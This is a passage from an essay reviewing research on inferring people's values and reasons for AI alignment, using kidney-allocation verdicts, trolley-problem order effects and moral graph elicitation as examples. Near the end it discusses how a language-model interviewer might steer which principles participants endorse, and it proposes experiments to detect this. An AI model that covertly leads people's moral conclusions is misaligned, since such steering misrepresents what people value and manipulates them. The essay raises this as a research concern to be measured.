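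Clifford and colleagues raised agreement between the executors to 78% by discarding weak principles early and rewriting doubtful ones using cases in which they had succeeded or failed. The rewritten principles reproduced about 65% of people's choices whether they were applied by the language model or by majority voting, which anyone can check by hand. But different constitutions could still do equally well, and a better-worded list is not necessarily closer to what people had in mind.

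Another way to choose between constitutions is to ask people for their reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase this in English. A longer reply explains that the chatbot doesn't know the two unfamiliar words and asks for more context. An annotator preferred the longer reply because the short one seemed a little snarky and dismissive. From her choice alone, we might have inferred that she likes detail. Bell and colleagues therefore derive principles from annotators' written explanations, and keep the principles that best predict people's choices.

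These explanations are the annotators' stated reasons, and some may be confabulated, so calling them their actual reasons is too generous. Checking principles against choices removes some bad explanations, but not those that happen to fit. If the kidney respondent wrote "A has children" after each of her first 20 verdicts, the principle of dependents would pass this check with 90% agreement.

Bell and colleagues also asked people to compare the resulting constitution with one produced by Inverse Constitutional AI. Participants preferred the new one, both for themselves and for governing AI systems more widely. But it also contained principles from a survey that asked people what values AI should follow. Those principles focused more on safety and fairness, so participants may have preferred the constitution because of them rather than the annotators' explanations. These preferences are also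 better evidence of what people endorse than of why annotators chose certain replies.

It may not be good evidence even of that. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people readily agree with abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and that their agreement can depend on wording, so "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" might get different levels of support. One proposed check is to make people trade principles off against each other and see whether the principles they endorsed predict their judgments of concrete cases. The pairs in which a younger childless patient competes with an older parent would provide this check for the kidney respondent.

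The annotators in these studies judged chatbot replies, and preferring a politer reply is hardly a moral verdict. *Morality is Contextual* (Freire and Khamassi, 2025) fitted a model to judgments closer to moral verdicts, made by 101 people on 300 scenarios. In each scenario, someone does something that would normally violate a rule against killing, deceiving or breaking the law, and participants could blame the person, support them or stay neutral. The model groups scenarios with the same kind of action if people judged them similarly, and treats each group as a moral context. It matched most people's judgments about 60% of the time, roughly double the rate for a language model that judged the scenarios directly.

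The groups make the model easier to inspect, but they describe what a population thinks. If most people excuse a certain lie, some may excuse it because it spares someone's feelings and others because the person lied to had no right to the truth. To learn about one person's reasons, we need at least a model of that person's verdicts.

### Editing rules and aggregation

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted a separate model to each person's verdicts on who should get a kidney. They wanted each model to be "cognitively faithful", meaning that it should follow roughly the same steps as the person, not just reach the same choices. They based the steps partly on the interviews in which people had thought aloud about kidney patients.

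The model first applies an editing rule, which turns each feature of a patient into a score. This rule can ignore the feature, count it only above a threshold, or give each additional unit less weight than the last. An aggregation rule then combines the scores to choose a patient. It can add up the scores, count the features that favour each patient, or use the most important feature on which the patients differ.

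Many rules have this form, so Cousins and colleagues narrow them down with axioms about H(A, B), the probability that a person chooses patient A over patient B.

- *Complementarity.* The order in which the patients appear makes no difference. If she chooses A over B 80% of the time, she chooses B over A 20% of the time, whoever comes first in the file.
- *Weak transitivity.* Anyone who knows how often she chooses A over B, and B over C, can work out how often she chooses A over C.
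- *Codomain span.* For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a possible second patient against whom she would choose the first with exactly that probability. This is a technical condition, and no finite set of patients can satisfy it.
- *Noninteractive compositionality.* If two of a patient's features change, we can work out the effect on her choice from the effects of changing each feature alone.
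- *Conditionally interactive compositionality.* This is a weaker version of the previous axiom. It allows certain features, called the context, to alter how the others count.

The first four axioms together imply that her choices follow the formula

H(A, B) = σ( Σᵢ [*h*ᵢ(Aᵢ) − *h*ᵢ(Bᵢ)] )

where Aᵢ is patient A's value on feature *i*, such as thirty years of life gained, and *h*ᵢ is the editing rule for that feature. The formula subtracts B's score from A's on each feature and adds up the differences. The S-shaped function σ converts the total into a probability, with a total of zero giving 50%. Roughly speaking, the first three axioms allow us to place all patients along a line, so that the distance between two patients determines how often she prefers one to the other. The fourth allows us to divide a patient's position into a contribution from each feature. If we replace the fourth axiom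 with the fifth, the editing rules may also depend on the context, so that years of life might count only for patients without dependents.

Suppose the respondent's editing rules give a patient 0.05 points for each year of life gained and one point for having any dependents. Patient A, with thirty years to gain and two children, gets 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 points. Patient B, with twelve years to gain and no dependents, gets 0.6. The difference is 1.9, so if σ is the standard logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), she chooses A 87% of the time. The prediction would be the same if A had only one child.

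Logistic regression is a special case of this formula in which every editing rule is a straight line. It multiplies the number of dependents by a fixed weight, so two dependents always count twice as much as one. The new model can therefore fit better only if a person's scores do not rise in a straight line, or if one feature changes how another counts.

### When two models predict equally well

Cousins and colleagues tested their model on data from two experiments in Boerstler and colleagues' study of how stable people's kidney verdicts are. The experiments had 15 and 40 participants, who gave an average of over 300 usable verdicts each. For each participant, the researchers fitted the model to 70% of the verdicts and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this 20 times with different random splits. They also tested it on five simulated decision-makers whose rules they had written. The table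 gives the average proportion of test verdicts that some of the models predicted correctly.

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For real people, the two-stage model's accuracy was 0.90 in both experiments, while logistic regression's was 0.90 in the first and 0.89 in the second. Each test in the second experiment used about 100 verdicts per person, so a difference of 0.01 is about one verdict. The standard deviations were 0.05 or 0.06. These accuracies give no real reason to think that the two-stage model is closer to how people decide.

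This would be unsurprising even if everyone used thresholds. Patients in these experiments had zero, one or two dependents. A threshold rule that gives one point for having any dependents scores them 0, 1 and 1, while a linear rule can score them 0, 0.5 and 1. The two rules often lead to the same choice, especially when other features clearly favour one patient. People also sometimes give different answers to the same hard case, and no model can predict all of those changes.

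The fitted models still describe people differently. In the two-stage model of one participant in the first experiment, dependents and alcohol consumption mattered most, one dependent counted almost as much as two, and years of life mattered only if a patient had no dependents. This model got 78% of the participant's verdicts right. Logistic regression got 76% right without representing either the threshold at one dependent or the interaction between dependents and years of life. A decision tree represented both but got only 70% right. The two-stage model and the tree are quite different, so their agreement is encouraging, but both were fitted to the same verdicts and might also have picked up the same accidents in the data.

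The researchers know the rule each simulated decision-maker follows, so they can check whether the fitted model recovers it, which they can't do with real people. One simulated decision-maker gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. It then subtracts patient B's total from patient A's, adds random noise, and chooses A if the result is above zero. The fitted model correctly found a jump between zero dependents and one, and another after six years of waiting. Its accuracy was only 76%, but because of the noise, even someone who knew the rule would be right only 84% of the time when the patients were one point apart.

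The fitted model recovered the simulated rule less completely for years of life. Suppose three patients would gain 5, 10 and 15 years, and are otherwise alike. The simulated rule gives the patient with more years a lead of one point in every pairing, whether the gap is five years or ten. Leads in the formula must add up, so if the third patient leads the second by one point and the second leads the first by one point, the third must lead the first by two. The fitted model can therefore only approximate this part of the rule, which also violates weak transitivity. The model still did well, which is reassuring for prediction but means that good predictions do not guarantee that a person's decisions have the structure the axioms require.

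A two-stage structure on its own is also very weak evidence about how anyone thinks. Cousins and colleagues prove that if we assume only complementarity and that we can list the possible patients, *any* pattern of choices fits a formula that scores each patient, takes the difference and converts it into a choice. For example, if the patients score 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a difference of 6 can only come from the patients who score 8 and 2. Each difference therefore identifies a pair, and the formula can convert it into whatever the person chose for that pair. Nobody decides this way, and the other axioms rule out such formulas, but then we need a reason to think people's choices satisfy those axioms.

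Researchers could test faithfulness better with cases in which the models disagree. If a participant seems to treat one dependent and two alike, they could offer her pairs in which one patient has two dependents and the other has one but would gain slightly more years. The threshold model predicts she will choose the patient with more years, while logistic regression may predict the opposite. They could also introduce patients with five dependents, whom a linear model would favour heavily and a threshold model would not. A few dozen such pairs would be more informative than hundreds of random ones. Researchers could also hide each feature until the participant asks to see it, and check whether she asks for features that her model ignores.

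Even a model that passed all these tests would describe only how a feature affects a person's verdicts, not why the person treats it that way. P18 in the kidney interviews had a moral reason for ignoring the number of dependents, but someone else might ignore it just to save time, and the same threshold would fit both people.

### The actual process or an idealised one

Cousins and colleagues aim to model how people actually decide, but they describe their axioms as characterising an *ideal* process. This is the process a person would prefer to follow if nothing constrained her, or the one that describes her judgments about what should be done. Real decisions sometimes violate complementarity and transitivity, so the researchers themselves ask whether ruling out such deviations aligns an AI system with the process people use or with an idealised version of it. They think both have virtues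 and leave the question open.

Suppose the kidney respondent tends to pick the patient on the left when a case is close, much as the stocking shoppers favoured the right. This tendency influences her verdicts, but complementarity prevents the model from representing it, so the model has to treat her extra choices of the left-hand patient as noise. Most people would want an AI system to ignore such an influence, and would not feel misunderstood if it did.

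But the axioms remove only certain kinds of inconsistency, and a person can be consistent in judgments she would disown. Suppose the respondent always marks down obese patients, and is ashamed of it when she notices. Her verdicts can satisfy all the axioms, and the fitted model will include her bias as an editing rule. The model then leaves out some of what influences her verdicts but keeps consistent prejudices that she would not endorse.

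The researchers could relax complementarity and estimate how much the left-hand position affects her choices. The model would then describe how she chooses more accurately, but they would still have to decide whether her preference for the left is one of her values or a mistake. The axioms already assume it is a mistake.

### Values and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that something has to settle it in advance, because behaviour alone cannot. Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, the method to which Cushman compared rationalisation. They represent a person's values by a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A "planner" *p* is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including all of the person's biases and errors. The result is a policy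 π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. So we have

*p*(R) = π

An observer sees only π and wants to find R. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows π completely, so further observation cannot help. Finding R is still much harder than breaking the tie between youth and dependents, which a few new cases could do.

A short proof shows that behaviour doesn't determine values. Let π be a person's policy and R any reward function. Let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever the person values. Then *p*(R) = π, so R is compatible with everything she does. Since this is true for every R, her behaviour rules out no values.

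We could exclude such a planner as absurd because it ignores the values it is supposed to serve, but that would still leave planners that do respond to values. If a planner *p* and values R produce π, define a new planner *p*′ that treats any set of values as *p* would treat their opposite, so that *p*′(X) = *p*(−X). Then *p*′(−R) = *p*(R) = π. Someone who competently pursues what she values therefore behaves exactly like someone who values the opposite and gets everything backwards.

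Suppose the kidney respondent would choose the younger patient in every possible pair. All of the following descriptions fit her verdicts perfectly:

| What she values | How she gets from her values to a verdict |
|---|---|
| Giving kidneys to the young | She chooses the patient she thinks has the better claim |
| Giving kidneys to the old | She always chooses the patient she thinks has the worse claim |
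| Nothing | She chooses the younger patient regardless |
| Adding as many years of life as possible | She lets a patient's youth override the number of years gained |

Scientists usually deal with too many hypotheses by preferring simple ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The shortest program that specifies a planner and values compatible with π needs only a few extra lines to apply the planner to the values, which gives π. With a few more, it can output "she values nothing and simply follows π". This empty description is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible one. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the values also takes only a few lines, so the backwards description is about as simple as the sensible one.

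They also argue that the true description is probably much more complex than the empty one, so a preference for simplicity would lead us away from it. A true description has to specify all of a person's biases, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could contrive a language in which the true description is the shortest. Their results are restricted to languages that can express the simple operations in the argument briefly, which seems reasonable.

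An AI system can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously, either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about AI systems whose information about rewards may be wrong. If the system has no information about which values are right, any policy it adopts will do at least half as badly by some reward function as the worst policy could do by any reward function.

One reply is that people work out each other's values all the time, and often agree. Hardly anyone would conclude that the respondent wants to help the old but gets everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions*, since people cannot have learned them from behaviour alone. I find this convincing, although it makes the theorem less alarming than it first sounds,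 because nobody has to take the backwards description seriously. The important choice is between descriptions that sensible people might accept, such as the first and last rows of the table, and shared assumptions may not be enough to settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

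Another reply is to use a better measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count how long a program takes to run, and show that the empty description still does well. They also consider requiring the planner and the values to be about equally complex. This would exclude the description on which she values nothing, but one could get around it by using different empty descriptions for different situations.

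Looking at how a person reaches her decisions is more promising. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She might call because she wants the money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has judged from his confidence that he will. Her action is the same in both cases, but she bases it on the cards in the first and on Bob's behaviour in the second, so we could tell them apart if we could inspect her decision procedure.

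The same goes for the two motives of Davidson's poisoner. But inspecting a brain is harder than reading a program whose variables have descriptive names. We would need to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their suggestion depends on this. Even if we found the procedure, we could not always tell values from mistakes. If we discovered that the thought of A's youth had caused the respondent's verdict, we would know her motivating reason, but we would still have to decide whether an AI system should treat her concern for youth as a value or as a bias that stops her from saving as many years of life as possible.

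Asking a person what she values would be useful, but Armstrong and Mindermann treat her answer as more behaviour to interpret. If she says "years of life are what matter", she may be reporting her values or repeating what sounds respectable. Her opinion of her own rationality can also change depending on how someone asks about it. To learn her values from her answer, we have to assume something about when people's answers are reliable.

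Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the situation is hopeless, and suggest looking for a small set of assumptions that would let a system learn the rest from data. One approach starts by assuming that people mostly choose what they value, with occasional random slips, and then adjusts the planner to fit a person's systematic errors. The starting assumption greatly affects what a system infers about the respondent. If she chooses the younger patient in 17 of 20 new pairs, although the older patient would gain more years, a system that treats departures from her values as random slips will conclude that she values youth. A system that assumes her values are what she would stand by after an afternoon's thought will count those 17 verdicts as mistakes if she would then favor the patient who would gain more years.

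## Studies of which principles people accept after reflection

Building an AI system that follows what the kidney respondent would stand by after an afternoon's thought requires finding out what that is. The obvious method is to give people time to think and then ask which principles they accept. Reflection should correct for accidents, such as which pair of patients a person considered first, but it may instead carry the effects of those accidents into the person's principles.

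### The order of the cases

When experiments found that irrelevant details sway people's verdicts, some philosophers replied that trained philosophers might be harder to sway than the ordinary people tested. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, calls this reply the "expertise defense".

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested it by giving philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The philosophers all had a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, and numbered about 280 by an early count in Cushman and Greene's *The Philosopher in the Theater* (2011). In one dilemma, Push, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by pushing a man into its path. In another, Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. Participants rated each act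 on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. The table gives the share who rated both acts the same.

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialise or claim competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The effect of order was about as large for philosophers as for anyone else. Most of the effect was on verdicts about Switch. People who had just condemned pushing the man tended to condemn diverting the boxcar too, but most people who had just accepted diverting the boxcar did not go on to accept pushing. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that, in general, order affects verdicts only on acts that people normally find acceptable, and only when they have just judged another act unacceptable.

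At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving several others is better than, worse than, or the same as causing it as a side effect. The doctrine of double effect implies that it is worse. Of the philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% said it was worse, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. The order of the cases therefore changed the share of philosophers who accepted the principle by 16 percentage points, and the share who treated the two cases alike by 19.

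*The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports a much larger difference when the order of a second pair of cases pushed people in the same direction. That pair concerned moral luck, for example whether a drunk driver who kills someone is worse than one who only hits a tree. When both pairs were in the order that encourages people to distinguish between the cases, 70% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, compared with 28% when both were in the opposite order. Among ethicists with PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%.

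Schwitzgebel thinks philosophers' skill with such cases lies less in applying stable principles than in choosing principles that rationalise their verdicts. Their choices can also be described more charitably. Suppose a philosopher has just rated Push and Switch the same, and sees that the doctrine treats them differently. She has to give up either the rating or the doctrine. Reflective equilibrium allows her to give up the doctrine, and her reasoning may be good. But it starts from a verdict she might not have given if she had seen the cases in the other order.

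The non-philosophers' acceptance of the doctrine did not shift this way. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them didn't connect the abstract question with cases they had read much earlier. If he is right, the order of the cases affected the philosophers' principles partly because philosophers are good at seeing what their verdicts imply.

People may also have learned something from the first case. Someone who judges Switch more harshly after Push may have noticed that both acts kill a person who was in no danger. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (Horne and Livengood, 2017) therefore distinguishes "updating effects", which researchers measure while participants are still working through the cases, from genuine ordering effects, which they measure after participants have seen all the cases. Updating could explain the shift in verdicts, but the shift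 in principles is harder to explain as learning, because by then all the philosophers had read the same cases. It is hard to see why the order of the cases would matter to evidence about ethics, although order does matter to some kinds of evidence (a smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile).

### Telling people to reflect

The philosophers may have answered too quickly, or may never have formed a view about these cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, looked into both possibilities with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions or wordings of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds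 after reading a case before answering. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a man in front of the boxcar.

The order of the scenarios again affected participants' ratings. On the seven-point scale, they rated the badness of diverting the boxcar at 3.2 on average when Switch came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Drop and Push seemed slightly less bad when they came second, by 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations. When Switch came first, 24% of participants rated Push and Switch the same, compared with 45% when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

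People told to reflect took about twice as long (typically 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49), and fewer of them rated their two cases the same (39% instead of 54%). But they showed no sign of being less influenced by the order of the cases, and the study was large enough to detect quite a small reduction in that influence.

Expertise didn't reduce the effect of order either. Of the philosophers, 77% were familiar with trolley problems and double effect, 40% said they already had a stable opinion about them, and 20% considered themselves experts on them. None of these groups was less affected by the order of the cases than other philosophers, although one would expect them to remember their earlier opinions and repeat them. Among the professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, while for all other philosophers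 the figures were 42% and 52%. The effect was larger among the specialists, but there were only about 100 of them, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Wording had an even larger effect than order. Some participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people, and chose between a programme that would save 200 for certain and one with a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Others read the same options described by how many people would die. A similar pair of scenarios concerned a nuclear accident. Among philosophers, 32% took the gamble when the options mentioned people saved and 79% when they mentioned deaths, compared with 43% and 83% of non-philosophers.

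A defender of the participants could say that "200 people will be saved" sounds like *at least* 200, which would make the safe option better than if it saved exactly 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect whenever people saw it, but it had less effect in the second scenario, after they had seen the opposite wording. Psychologists used to group such framing effects with priming effects, in which barely noticeable cues supposedly influence people's judgments. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, argues that only the framing effects are real, so doubts about priming are no reason to dismiss these results.

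The results about principles differed from those of 2012. This time, 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing it second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 points in the unexpected direction to 6 points in the expected one, so it excludes the earlier study's 16-point effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the questionnaire had changed. For instance, participants now read about diseases and nuclear accidents between the boxcar scenarios and the question about the doctrine, and no longer read about moral luck. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to tell whether the effect would have recurred. We should therefore be much less confident that order affects philosophers' principles than that it affects their verdicts.

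Two other results suggest that the cases people read can affect which principles they accept. Push involves shoving the victim and Drop does not, but both use his death as a means, so the doctrine of double effect treats them alike. Yet 60% of the non-philosophers who had read Push accepted the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had read Drop. Some of the Push readers may have felt a strong difference between Push and Switch and attributed it to a principle about means and side effects, when part of it came from the shove. The philosophers showed a similar but weaker tendency that could be due to chance. Their views on personal, face-to-face harm did differ depending on which case they had read. After Drop, 32% called it *better* than impersonal harm, compared with 22% after Push. However, the researchers tested many such comparisons, and a few would probably be significant by chance.

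Participants thought alone about a boxcar scenario for less than two minutes, which is also a poor substitute for the respondent's afternoon. Nobody argued with them, and they couldn't compare the order in which they saw the scenarios with the other order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still expect that people with enough expertise would not be swayed, although they have not found that level of expertise.

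### Where the principles come from

According to Cushman and Greene, people often derive explicit moral principles from their intuitive verdicts on cases. They think a philosopher who looks for a principle to fit her intuitions is doing roughly what ordinary people do when they justify a verdict they have already given.

Cushman and Greene's main example is the distinction between killing someone and letting them die. The United States Supreme Court relied on this distinction in 1997 when it upheld New York's ban on physician-assisted suicide. Cushman and Greene trace it to the way people think about causes and intentions in general, including where no moral question arises. If John rolls a ball at twelve bowling pins and Jane merely lets a ball roll towards them, people say that John caused the pins to fall more than Jane did, and are more inclined to say that he meant to. Moral judgments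 about harm depend heavily on who caused it and who intended it, so if a child stands in place of the pins, John seems worse than Jane. People then notice that they regularly judge harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions, and state this as a principle.

People's judgments about how much punishment someone deserves depend more on causation than their judgments about whether she did wrong. If the distinction between acts and omissions works through causation, it should therefore affect judgments about punishment more, and Cushman and his colleagues found that it did. They also scanned the brains of people judging harmful omissions. A region that people use when they deliberately apply abstract rules was most active in those who condemned the omissions. If people were applying a rule that excuses omissions, it should have been most active in those who excused them. The result suggests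 that it takes effort to judge omissions to be as bad as acts, and that the distinction comes easily, though inferring what people are thinking from activity in one brain region is always risky.

This account allows for people to reject some of what their intuitions suggest. People often reject physical force as a reason once they notice that it affected their verdicts, as some participants in the experiments on contact did. Cushman and Greene take this as a sign that ordinary people, too, make some progress toward reflective equilibrium. But physical force is easy to notice because it is part of the story. A reader of the boxcar story can't tell from it that she would have judged it differently if it had come first, and reflection can hardly remove an influence she never suspects.

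If Cushman and Greene are right, a principle that the kidney respondent endorses this evening may largely summarise the verdicts she gave this morning. The principle could still be a good one, since psychological findings about bowling pins don't settle whether killing is worse than letting die. But if her principles match her verdicts, a researcher can't treat the two as independent evidence of what she values.

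### One counterexample

A judgment about a case can also be a strong reason to give up a principle. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied the principle that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with this, often strongly. But almost everyone also thinks it would be wrong to kill a healthy person and use his organs to save five dying patients, even though this would save the most lives.

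In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged several short stories. The last story was the organ transplant for some and an ordinary story without a moral dilemma for the others. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle by moving a marker along an unnumbered line, which made the exact answer hard to remember. About six hours later, 67 of them came back and rated the principle again, among other statements and stories that helped disguise the study's purpose.

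People who had read about the transplant agreed less with the principle, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay. The transplant group's ratings did not change reliably between the two occasions, so the story probably had not merely upset people for a few minutes.

A second experiment, with 117 people who completed both parts, tested whether people revise a principle only if asked about it immediately. When researchers asked immediately, a randomly chosen person from the control group agreed with the principle more than a randomly chosen person from the transplant group about 82% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Six hours later, the figure was 80%. Among people who first saw the principle six hours after the story, it was 67%. So some people seem to have revised the principle without prompting. The effect may be weaker without an early question, but the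 groups, of 26 to 36 people, were too small to tell.

About two-thirds of the participants in each experiment did not return for the follow-up. Horne and colleagues found no reliable difference between the early ratings of those who returned and those who did not, which is some evidence that dropout did not bias the results. The follow-up also came only six hours later, so people who had given up a principle may have accepted it again within days.

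It is less clear what the participants changed their minds about. Lerner (2013) notes that people often accept false generalisations such as "all ducks lay eggs", although only female ducks do. Someone who first agreed that we should "always" save the most lives may have meant that we usually should. The transplant story may then have led her to read "always" literally and agree less with the sentence, even if her view about what to do in any particular case stayed the same. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have taken "whatever means necessary" to include killing, but think most did. To find out what changed, they could have asked participants before and after the story about several other ways of saving lives.

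The experiment still illustrates why a change in endorsement need not be a failure of reflection, because the people who read about the transplant had considered a relevant case that the control group had not. In the boxcar experiments, people considered the *same* cases and reached different conclusions. Anyone measuring a respondent's endorsed reasons would want her answers to depend on which relevant cases she has considered, but not on whatever led to the different conclusions in the boxcar experiments.

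### The moral graph

Interviews can give people more help with reflection than a 15-second delay does, but they take a lot of time. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a language model conduct them. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, and their procedure, moral graph elicitation, typically took 15 minutes:

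1. The participant chooses one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One is from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, another is from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and the last is about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6.
2. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If she offers a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asks what good thing the rule protects, or what she paid attention to when she once acted on this value herself.
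3. GPT-4 writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The list should leave out anything that matters only as a means to something else. The participant can edit the card until she is satisfied.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which an imaginary person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three such stories and says whether the person became wiser.
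5. If most participants who judge a transition say yes, it becomes an arrow in a network, the moral graph, pointing from the less wise value to the wiser one.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another in some context if a person who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second, because the first made clear what was important about the second or balanced it with other concerns. For example, participants thought it was wiser for a chatbot to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints.

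The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them, to find the wisest values. A value ranks highly if it improves on values that improve on others. They hoped this would identify expertise without anyone having to name the experts. In the abortion scenario, a card called "Informed Autonomy", from someone who had faced that decision herself, rose to the top as more people took part, whereas it slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it is only one example.

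Nearly everyone (97%) ended up with a values card. The final graph contained 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, and the arrows almost never formed a loop. 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the graph was fair, even if others had not voted their value the wisest. People who started with ideological slogans were just as likely as others to say their values expressed what they cared about.

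These figures are impressive for such divisive subjects, but it is not obvious what they measure. The card records what a participant says guides her choices, so it contains her stated reasons. Participants express endorsement when they vote on which value is wiser, but they are voting on what an imaginary person learned, and most would not have lived through that change themselves. Feeling well represented is different from both stating a reason and endorsing a value. Choice blindness experiments show that people can sincerely defend an answer they never gave, so a participant who recognises herself in a card may have discovered what she values or may have accepted a flattering description.

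The stories are a bigger problem. To write one, GPT-4 looks for something that both values are about, then explains what the second value clarifies. The participant therefore reads a short argument for the transition but none for the reverse. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the model's biases can affect the method. They present the shortage of circles in the graph as evidence of coherence, but we would also expect few circles if GPT-4 had its own consistent view of which values were wiser and people tended to go along with its stories.

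### Whether the interviewer produces the answer

How much this matters depends on how easily a model can change people's minds. In experiments, language models instructed to persuade have shifted people's political views and weakened their belief in conspiracy theories.

GPT-4's task in the moral graph interviews was to ask people about their values, not to win a debate, so we can't assume that it influenced them nearly as much as it would in a debate. But an interviewer can influence people without arguing. It chooses the follow-up questions and the wording of the card, and a participant who believes it is only helping her think has little reason to guard against its influence.

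Persuasion does not always distort a respondent's answer. If the model tells the kidney respondent that the transplant would give A thirty more years of life and B only twelve, and she changes her principle because of this, she has responded to a good reason. Persuasion is a concern when a respondent's conclusion depends on the interviewer's leanings.

Researchers could measure this directly by taking 600 people who had chosen patient A, giving them all the same facts, and randomly assigning them to three groups of 200. The first group would think the matter through with a written list of questions and no model. The second would talk to a model with hidden instructions to lean towards years gained, and the third to a model with hidden instructions to lean towards dependents. If 70% of the second group endorsed maximising years gained but only 40% of the third did, the models' leanings would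 have shifted endorsement by 30 percentage points. The first group would show how many people reach that principle without talking to a model. Ordinary interviewers have no such instructions, so the researchers should also compare several models from different developers that have only been asked to help people reflect. If people assigned to different models endorsed different principles, at least some of those models would be leading them.

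The stories need a simpler control. For every story in which someone moves from value A to value B, GPT-4 could write an equally good one in which someone moves from B to A, and different participants could judge each. If most participants thought the person had become wiser in both stories, their votes would reflect GPT-4's writing rather than the values. Similarly, researchers could show some participants a stranger's card. If nearly 89% also felt well represented by that card, the original figure would be very weak evidence that participants' own cards represented them.

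The order of cases can affect people's verdicts even when they reflect, so each participant's interview should present the cases in a random order. A week or more later, the participant should say, without the model's help, which principle she accepts, and then judge new cases on which the principles give different verdicts. This would take longer than 15 minutes, and many people would drop out, as they did after only six hours in the counterexample experiments.

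Researchers could also tell people what may have influenced them and let them reconsider. When a reader suggested doing this with the philosophers, Schwitzgebel replied that he didn't know whether learning about the effect of order would reduce it or increase it by making them more anxious to be consistent. He added that even if their answers became stable, they might have settled on the wrong ones. Researchers could likewise tell the respondent that her interviewer had instructions to favour years gained, and then let her hear the best case for dependents from a model with the opposite instructions. If she then dropped the principle, it would be hard to say she had endorsed it. If she kept it, she might still be wrong about who should get the kidney, but we would have a better reason to call the principle hers.

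## Which reasons an AI system should infer

A hospital has one kidney and three new patients who need it.

| Patient | Age | Dependents | Years of life the transplant would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30 | None | 10 |
| D | 50 | Two children | 10 |
| E | 45 | None | 18 |

The kidney respondent's quick verdicts favour youth, so she would pick C. If asked why, she would say she goes by dependents, which favours D. After an afternoon to think it over, she would endorse adding as many years of life as possible, which favours E. An AI system that correctly inferred all this from her verdicts and a few interviews would still have to decide how to allocate the kidney. More data about her wouldn't help, because the three findings don't contradict each other, and none of them settles who *should* get it.

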